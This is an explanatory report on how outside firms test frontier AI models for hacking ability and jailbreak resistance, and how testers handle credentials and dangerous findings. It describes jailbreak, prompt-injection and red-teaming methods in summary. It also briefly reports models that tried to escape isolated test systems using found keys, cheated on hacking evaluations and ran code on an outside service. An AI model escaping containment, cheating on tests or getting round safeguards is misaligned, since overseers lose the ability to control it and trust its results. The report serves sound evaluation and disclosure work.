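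The original SOLVE covers a single task. Irregular has since published SOLVE+, which covers whole operations and includes a worked score. It splits an operation into steps and rates each on five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, social engineering (deceiving people) and operational security (staying hidden). It combines the five with this formula, where *c* is the score on each capability and *n* is the number of capabilities:

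$$\text{step score} = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

The subtraction cancels out any capability with a score of zero. If a step scores 3.0 on exploit development, 1.9 on operational security and zero on the rest, the sum is 20.1 + 6.7 + 3, or 29.8. Subtracting 4 leaves 25.8, whose natural logarithm is 3.2. Operational security therefore adds only 0.2 to the score for exploit development, the harder skill.

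The same formula combines the steps into a score for the operation. Evaluators then score planning and coordination once for the whole operation and add a fifth of that score, so planning and coordination can contribute at most two points.

Irregular's example is a ten-step exercise by MITRE, a US research organisation. It imitates APT29, a hacking group that many analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, moving to a second computer, scores 3.4, and the next hardest scores 3.0. Planning scores 4.2, which adds 0.84 to the total of 5.4.

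Every step in the exercise is easy on Irregular's scale, but the whole operation is of medium difficulty because adding steps raises the score. Ten steps that each scored 3.0 would combine to about 5.3 before planning was added. Irregular's early results support this choice, since models that handled single tasks well failed completely when they had to combine them. But because the total depends on both the number of steps and their difficulty, two operations with the same total can demand very different skills, so Irregular publishes the step scores beside the total.

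Anthropic used SOLVE in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to measure how well the model found and exploited flaws, according to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*. Irregular says other leading developers use it too, and bases the difficulty levels of its own testing platform on SOLVE scores. But SOLVE can't score a task whose flaw nobody has found yet, because the evaluator has to know what the flaw is, so Irregular needed another method for tests on real software.

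### FrontierCyber

Irregular released that test, FrontierCyber, in June 2026 after six months of work. Each challenge consists of a real system, a goal and a fixed starting position. For example, the model might have to read the contacts on a physical phone, starting with the access of an ordinary app. It gets no hint about where to look. To confirm a success, Irregular hides a string that the model can recover only by reaching the goal.

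Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the company scores each challenge's difficulty twice because nobody knows the solution. Before any model runs, Irregular predicts the difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how strong the defences are, how many steps an attack would probably take, and how thoroughly other researchers have already searched the software. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. After the runs, it compares its predictions with what the models achieved.

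A model can also earn partial credit. On one phone, Irregular installs an app with a unique name that a web browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in the model's reasoning during an attack through the browser, the model has probably bypassed one of the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the goal. Automated checks confirm full solutions, while human experts judge partial ones with help from an AI grader that Irregular calibrates against the experts' judgments.

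The set changes as products and defences change, so Irregular dates each edition and compares models only when they are tested on the same edition at the same time. The same edition could be easier three months later, because the flaws in the products may have become public by then.

The first full results were for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 19 of 197 challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points out that each solution broke into a system in current use. These systems included a database server and several current phone models with the latest security updates. Irregular reported the flaws to the companies or projects responsible. It didn't regard them as a new level of danger because GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones.

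One of Sol's successes, breaking out of a restricted environment for running code, was less of a discovery than the others. Sol noticed that the maintainers had added a fix to the public source code 55 minutes before the test began, guessed that the installed version was still vulnerable, and broke out five hours after the fix appeared. The fixed release came out four days later. This is good evidence that attackers could exploit a flaw before most users can update, but it gives little evidence that Sol could have found the flaw by itself.

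In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34 on the same edition. Sol's share rose from about 10% in June to 15%, although Irregular reports no change to the model. The rise could reflect different challenges, newly public flaws or a better set-up. Comparing Astra's September result with Sol's June result would therefore overstate the gain.

The results also raise doubts about the difficulty predictions. Sol succeeded on 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard, while Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. With good predictions, success rates would fall as difficulty rose, but both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular warns against reading much into a single challenge, but these figures cover whole difficulty bands. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, though Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against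 Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that there are only seven. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each would fail all seven about 21% of the time.

### Irregular's results, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested o3 and o4-mini for OpenAI in 2025. The models sometimes planned well, for instance by building their own copy of a target to practise on, but at other times they ignored essential information they had found. They solved none of the hard challenges, and Irregular concluded that they didn't pose a significant risk as tools for attack.

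GPT-5, released that August, was better at planning several steps ahead, but it sometimes identified the right path and didn't take it. Irregular judged that it was still not a dependable tool for attackers. Irregular also lists work with Anthropic that year on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Claude 4 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but gives no scores for them in that account.

The published figures are detailed enough to compare from GPT-5.2-Codex onwards. The table shows average success rates on the three groups of Atomic Challenges and results on CyScenarioBench. A scenario counts as solved if the model completed it at least once.

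| Model | Attacking networks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evading detection | Scenarios solved | Average scenario success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5 of 11 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

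The biggest change is in the scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as strong on separate skills but unable to combine them into an operation without human guidance, and says better prompting and tools might have helped. Astra now completes most scenarios at least once. The last two columns measure different things. GPT-5.5 solved more than half of the scenarios at least once but failed in about three out of four attempts. An attacker can often try again, but each failure gives defenders another chance to notice.

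Scores on evasion tasks have barely changed, from 49% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 52% for Astra. Astra scored 100% on the other two groups of tasks, so the two of the 22 Atomic Challenges that it failed on every attempt must have been evasion tasks. GPT-5.5 and Sol had each solved all 22 at least once. Small differences in the table mean little, because when Irregular ran Sol again alongside Astra, Sol scored 94% on networks and 85% on flaws, several points below its June figures.

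Irregular's scores were only one input to OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyberattack capability but not Critical. Irregular had found that the model would significantly help novices and moderately skilled attackers, and could even help experts, but had shortcomings in staying hidden. OpenAI's main argument against a Critical rating came from its own tests on widely used, well-defended software, in which GPT-5.5 produced promising leads over several days but never a complete working attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls High a conservative rating and says Irregular's results help put that rating in context.

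OpenAI concluded that Sol's gains were "broad but shallow" and might not remove the obstacles that attackers face against well-defended targets. Irregular agreed about hardened targets in its report. It tested Sol without the released product's cyber safeguards, a detail that OpenAI's card left out.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra were more alarming than Irregular's. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI says that it could no longer rule out Critical, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. By September it had designated Astra Critical. Irregular found that attackers could use Astra to do meaningful harm to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's own experts did. Besides the browser attack, Socket reports that Astra built a working exploit against the hardened core of an operating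 system within 12 hours. In Irregular's browser challenge, by contrast, one of the browser's main protections was off.

The two sets of tests used different targets and methods, so they don't contradict each other. They show that a developer with more time and staff can find abilities that its outside tester misses. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's failures against hardened targets, it might have rated Astra too low.

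### Other firms, and firms testing their own products

Few other private companies have a role comparable to Irregular's. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes three outside assessments of hacking ability, one by Irregular and the others by the US and UK government institutes. Other security firms only help build tests that the UK institute, AISI, runs and judges. Crystal Peak Security helped build the capture-the-flag tasks, and SpecterOps, a US company, helped build AISI's newest cyber range.

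Some firms test models without working for the developer. Irregular tested the publicly released version of GLM-5.3, which refused no tasks and completed three of 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for a model with downloadable weights. Lyptus drew on ten security professionals and 291 tasks to estimate that models' hacking ability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder, which reported on the Lyptus study, did not mention any developer's involvement.

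Security companies may also report how well AI performs in their own products. Armadin, which sells continuous automated red-teaming, says its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts. This is a useful warning about what a skilled team can add to a model, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do alone. Nobody outside Armadin chose the conditions or judged the results.

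### Have models outgrown the tests?

Armadin's co-founder David Slater used that experience to argue that the public tests were "totally saturated" and "useless" by late 2025. He thought existing tests covered only the basics, and wanted longer attacks tested in environments that resemble a working company's systems, with the effort and cost of each attack measured. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, published in July 2026, argues more broadly that governments and companies can no longer use the old tests to predict what a new model will be able to do.

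Irregular largely accepts the diagnosis. It says that saturated tests can still confirm that a model has reached a known level, detect a loss of ability or compare smaller models, but can't measure the limits of the best ones. Its solution is harder tests, first scenarios and then FrontierCyber. It also reports that GPT-5.5's cost per success on the scenarios was 2.7 times lower than GPT-5.4's.

The weakness of this reply is that the harder tests quickly become too easy. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that when Irregular introduced its scenarios, no model it had tried could solve any of them. By September 2026, Astra had solved nine of ten. In May, AISI likewise reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest short-form tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, they would have succeeded so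 often that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task they could handle.

AISI responded with Zero Energy, a cyber range that provided much of what Slater had asked for. It simulates a research company with strong defences and no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every time, while Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 of 11 for Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run cost $429 for Astra and $168 for the newer model.

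The perfect scores are less decisive than they appear. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. The range had automated security software, but no staff or AI system responded to the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI plans to strengthen the range's isolation and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

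The lack of a live defence is the largest remaining gap, and it matters more because Irregular's scores have stalled on evasion. Irregular says it could add this pressure to FrontierCyber by requiring a model to reach its goal without setting off specified alarms, but it lists this as a future extension.

Making tests more realistic also makes them harder to contain. Slater told Axios that models try to escape from isolated test systems, sometimes with access keys they find there, and in 2026 some of Irregular's own tests reached real companies. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of AISI's hacking samples, and GPT-5.5 in 15%. In one unsolvable task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

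## Jailbreak testing by red-teaming firms

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the released product's cyber safeguards to find out what the model could do. Jailbreak testers leave the safeguards on and measure how much effort it takes to get a blocked answer. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,000 hostile prompts written by experts, makes the same distinction. It treats SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test as measuring what a model knows, and its own prompts as measuring whether the model will help someone who means harm.

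A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies (2025) reported that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. A developer therefore needs to test both capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum puts safeguard testing second, once a model has crossed a capability threshold.

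A model that refused every request would pass any jailbreak test but be useless, so Fortress pairs each hostile prompt with a harmless one and scores needless refusals separately. SecureBio's BioTIER does something similar for biology. Both use fixed prompts, whereas a red-teaming firm can keep changing its attacks until one works.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

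Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that block some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets only these probably harmless requests past the classifiers. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because an attacker usually needs many answers to do serious damage.

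Testers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, requires an attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI's biology bounties require a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question in a set. A jailbreak that works on 80% of questions would be universal by FAR.AI's standard, but it would have only about an 11% chance of getting every answer in one pass through a ten-question set, and a 33% chance with five questions.

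The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where someone else has planted the instructions. Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-6 Astra were prompt injections. Their low success rate is reassuring for people who let Astra read their email, but it is little evidence of whether Astra would help a user plan a cyberattack.

### Contracts, contests and bounties

One way developers pay for jailbreak testing is by contracting a firm to test a model privately, often before release. FAR.AI does pre-release testing for many frontier developers, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixes and don't promise to act.

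A contest sets one task and rewards whoever completes it first. OpenAI calls its biology programmes bug bounties, but the early ones worked like contests with vetted entrants. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025 and challenged researchers to get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions with one prompt. The next two had these terms:

| Model | Applications open | Task | Main prize |
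|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | Ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Five questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again reserved the full prize for the first success, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion. This keeps the cost predictable, but a second team that finds a different jailbreak has no claim to the main prize, even if that jailbreak is just as dangerous and needs a different fix.

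A bug bounty is a standing offer to reward people who report flaws. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its GPT-5.5 contest into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 to $50,000. Anthropic runs a private bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Since July it has also accepted reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic doesn't pay for these Fable 5 reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement.

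Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no other frontier developer with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI's bounty terms require all prompts, answers and findings to be kept confidential, so the public may never learn whether anyone won the prize, although its size is known.

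### What FAR.AI and Gray Swan found

Some of the most detailed public results come from tests that the firms designed and published themselves. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. It collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and wrote software to combine them. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its press release, reports 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, with these results:

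| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. The $58 estimate assumes that the attacker makes little effort and already has FAR.AI's software. It does not measure how much faster a skilled attacker would be. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already use defences against.

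The identical conditions are the main strength of this test. Developers tend to compare a new model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did when it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. That comparison shows an improvement but doesn't help a buyer choose between companies.

Gray Swan also started publishing comparisons in late 2026, with its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that prompt-injection attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model with downloadable weights, 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. It is also developing 12 safety benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's last place suggests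 that the partnership didn't bias the results in Nvidia's favor.

### Why a low success rate can mislead

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the success rate per attempt. Kumari's *Explained* (2026), an article in Business Standard, reports that Anthropic tried 10,000 jailbreak prompts on a model with and without its Constitutional Classifiers. The success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

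$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 4.4%, ten attempts give a 36% chance of success, and 100 attempts give a 99% chance.

For this reason Gray Swan reports the success rate within 15 attempts. By the same formula, its results of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol imply success rates of roughly 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. The table shows how the chance of success changes as an attacker makes more attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | After 15 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 500 attempts |
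|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (Anthropic's classifiers) | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.1% (Sol, prompt injection) | 27% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.6% (Astra, prompt injection) | 8.5% | 45% | 95% |

OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate also leaves 8.5% of requests not refused, but that rate is measured per request and comes from jailbreak tests, not prompt injection tests.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because attempts aren't independent. Every attack may fail in some scenarios, so the true figure for 500 attempts could be well below 95%. But a skilled attacker learns from failures, which would raise it. Developers also watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, and a user may lose access long before attempt 500.

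Universal jailbreaks also matter because attackers who use them make fewer failed attempts for monitoring to detect. If an attacker needs ten separate answers and each attempt has a 4.4% chance of working, getting them takes about 227 attempts on average, and the 217 failures might alert the developer. With a universal jailbreak that works three times out of four, it takes about 13 attempts.

AISI also measures the expert time needed to find a jailbreak. Davies reported in December 2025 that this had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Expert time is easier to interpret than a success rate because it includes the work of inventing an attack as well as running it. But it depends heavily on the attackers, so results from two teams are comparable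 only if the teams are similarly skilled.

### What a failed search proves

AISI had broken every system it had tested by the time of Davies' talk. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none scored as well under jailbreak attack as in its ordinary safety tests. When a firm reports finding no jailbreaks, it is safest to assume that it ran out of time, money or ideas.

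If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate of attacks of that kind is probably below 0.3%, by the standard statistical rule for a run of failures. FAR.AI's result for Sol and Fable 5 supports a claim of about that strength. The result doesn't cover techniques outside FAR.AI's collection or the attacks that FAR.AI held back, and FAR.AI says a clean result doesn't certify a model as secure.

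FAR.AI published its clean result for Sol on 29 July 2026. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak found by somebody else had got Sol to help with cyberattacks. The caution was necessary because FAR.AI's search, though large, had missed this jailbreak.

A team given six hours with a model that takes seven hours to break would probably report that the safeguards held. The report would be accurate, but a reader who didn't know the time limit would trust the safeguards far too much. When testers find no jailbreak, their report should therefore state the hours spent, the number of attempts, the testers' experience and the exact version of the safeguards.

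Retesting old jailbreaks is more conclusive but narrower. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing on Astra and then launched new automated attacks. A rerun can show whether a later change to the model has undone a fix, but not whether other jailbreaks exist.

### Grading how bad a jailbreak is

Counting jailbreaks gives a trivial bypass the same weight as a catastrophic one, and in June 2026 that difference became a political problem. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

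Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the episode as a plain failure of the safeguards because someone had got past the restriction. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what an attacker gained from it and called it minor, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests than before.

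On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing to draft a shared way to grade jailbreaks. Project Glasswing gives trusted partners access to Anthropic's strongest hacking models for defence. Axios described the aim as measuring a jailbreak's impact, not just whether one is possible.

In July, Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores four things and adds them up:

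- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating. The grader may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

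*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bounty platform 0DIN, uses different criteria to score jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of vendors and models affected makes up 40% of the score, and flexibility across subjects and the danger of the answers make up 30% each. A jailbreak that gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere would score zero on Anthropic's scale, but at least 6 on 0DIN's if it were fully flexible and produced the most dangerous answers.

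By 9 November the Frontier Model Forum had published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores the same four factors from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most, and a three on that factor means the jailbroken model is about as capable in an attack as one with no safeguards. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, so the industry still had no finished standard in December. The framework covers only cyberattack, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave want equivalents for biology and other catastrophic risks.

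When jailbreaks are graded against existing tools, one that unlocks a task in a better-protected model scores zero for capability gain if another company's poorly protected model will already do the same task. This is a fair estimate of the extra harm, but it means the least careful developer can lower the severity ratings of everyone else's failures.

The scale also doesn't specify who grades jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. They want developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. For example, Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but it was Anthropic that judged the Amazon jailbreak to be minor.

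## Security duties and the handling of dangerous findings

A specialist tester must protect the confidential material a developer lends it, including snapshots of unreleased models, helpful-only versions, internal documents, and the passwords and API keys that give access to them. It must also protect information that would help an attacker no matter who owned it, such as a correct answer about altering a virus, working attack code or a jailbreak. Private test questions need protection too, because some describe hazardous work and because a leaked test is no longer a reliable measure.

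A jailbreak is both a developer's secret and a dangerous finding, since it exposes a weakness in the product and shows others how to misuse it. Contracts mostly deal with the developer's secrets, while the rules for dangerous findings come largely from testers' own policies and voluntary guidance.

### Models, documents and credentials

The tightest controls apply to people who work on a developer's premises. METR and Redwood, which also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both had an escort and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

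Most specialist testers work remotely, so developers need other controls. Besides expiring accounts and activity logs, Charnock and colleagues suggest a non-disclosure agreement and rules of engagement, signed by both sides. The developer would also encrypt the files it sends, divide sensitive duties between people and ban wireless connections on devices it doesn't own. Developers may not follow all of these suggestions.

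Security controls cannot erase what a tester remembers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer could demand exclusivity, but then the tester could no longer compare different companies' models.

Transcripts are harder to manage than logins. A transcript records the prompts, the answers and any actions the model took, so one from a helpful-only biology test contains both kinds of secret. Before a penetration test, an authorised attack on a client's systems, security teams normally agree on the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials and the conditions for stopping, according to SC Media's opinion column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The two sides also agree how long to keep the evidence and when to destroy it, and the tester must notify the client if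 it comes across real operational data.

Specialist testers rarely publish their security terms. SecureBio's published rules don't cover where it keeps transcripts, when it deletes them or how quickly it would report a security breach. Its contracts may, but outsiders can't check.

Deleting transcripts early protects secrets but destroys evidence. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched more than 141,000 past hacking runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, which it could not have done if the records had been deleted. SC Media's columnist wants contracts to let clients ask, months later, whether their tests ran on a set-up that turned out to be faulty. To answer, testers would need to keep a record of the configuration for every run. These records contain little that an attacker could use, so a tester could keep them for years and delete the model's answers sooner.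 They would show which runs a fault had affected, but not what the model did in them.

### Unauthorised access through a contractor

The best-documented case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that they proved this with screenshots and a live demonstration.

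Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's explanation of how a group gained access to the model. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company for which they had evaluated those models under contract. The group then guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic used for its other models. It knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, one of the companies that supplied participants for the weapons-planning trial that Deloitte graded. To avoid attracting attention, the group gave Mythos harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

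Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California state security bulletin, records Anthropic's later statement that it had revoked the access. The intrusion seems reasonably certain, since revoking access implies that someone had it. The group's claim that it could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models rests on one anonymous source.

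It is much less certain that the contractor was a specialist tester. Bloomberg withheld its name for security reasons, and "evaluating" a model can mean anything from testing it for dangerous abilities to rating its answers for training. There is no publicly confirmed leak of a developer's secrets through SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan or any other named specialist tester.

The case is still a warning about how developers issue credentials. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor with access. But a login for evaluating other models apparently also gave access to Mythos. A developer can prevent this by limiting each login to named models. Charnock and colleagues recommend this principle of least privilege, which would have worked even if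 the vendor's security was poor.

Attackers also target the suppliers that testers and developers share. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor after getting in through a compromised open-source tool, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October intrusion at Comet, which makes Opik, a platform for testing AI applications. The intruder used an API key from an inactive account and obtained 29 more keys. Comet doesn't test models for dangerous abilities, but any tester that stored its keys on a platform like Opik would depend on that platform's security.

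### Dangerous answers and jailbreaks

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from a biology test by who may see it.

| Who may see it | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, harmless example tasks, the kind of people who took part, the main results and the limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Detailed attack scenarios, full methods, detailed analysis, and how testers improved the model's performance |
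| Only those responsible for the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, the data used to train it for a biology task, and private test sets |

The results can change the tier. A tester would normally publish its main finding, but not if the finding confirmed a new biological threat. A specific weakness stays private until the developer fixes it or a set period passes. The Forum suggests 12 months. Without a time limit, a developer could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by never fixing it. But OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about seven months, so with a 12-month limit the public might learn of a weakness only after most users had moved to another model.

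SecureBio uses BioTIER to decide what to leave out of its own reports. This holds SecureBio to the standard it sets for models, since it won't publish what it thinks a chatbot shouldn't tell a stranger. BioTIER is a fixed list and can't anticipate new discoveries, so SecureBio's consultations with outside experts matter most for the most unusual findings.

Testers also have to consider which computers a dangerous exchange passes through. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing traceable fake passwords and links. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords* reports that at least three providers exposed the data, and that some retained prompts despite a setting that was supposed to prevent it. These providers host or resell access to models, so the findings are not evidence about direct connections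 to OpenAI or Anthropic. They do give testers a good reason to run models with downloadable weights on their own machines.

### How SecureBio protects its questions

SecureBio's rules try to prevent a leak, detect one and limit the damage.

SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself as a holdout set. It has promised to state in future reports which of its tests are private, shared or public. Comparing a model's scores on the holdout set and the shared tasks can reveal a leak only if the holdout set is large. If a tester held back 70 of 320 questions, and a model got 60% on the shared ones and 50% on the held-back ones, chance alone could easily produce that gap. The gap would have to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant by the usual test.

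SecureBio adds marker text, called a canary string, to its tests. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included such a file. But a model that can't reproduce it may still have learned the questions, either because it never memorised the string or because someone copied the questions without it. SecureBio therefore also checks whether its tasks have appeared publicly.

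Testing a closed model on a holdout set sends the questions to the developer's servers. SecureBio bans training on them and withholds the answer keys, which limits the damage. A developer that broke its contract with SecureBio could still hire virologists to answer the questions, though this would be slow and expensive. SecureBio states that its precautions against harmful misuse would hold even if a developer violated the contract, but doesn't explain how.

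Reporting only overall scores also hides mistakes in the test, because a developer that can't see which answers SecureBio marked wrong can't point out that one of them was right.

SecureBio promises to issue corrections to its published redacted reports if it finds errors or changes its mind, and to keep a dated log of changes to its rules. Readers can use the log to check whether SecureBio loosened a rule just before an awkward report.

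### Reporting flaws in other people's software

When a model breaks into a current product, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Irregular's tests, the tester has a working attack on something other people use. The normal way to report the flaw is coordinated disclosure. The finder privately sends the maintainer enough detail to reproduce the flaw, the maintainer prepares a fix, and they publish the details once users can install the fix.

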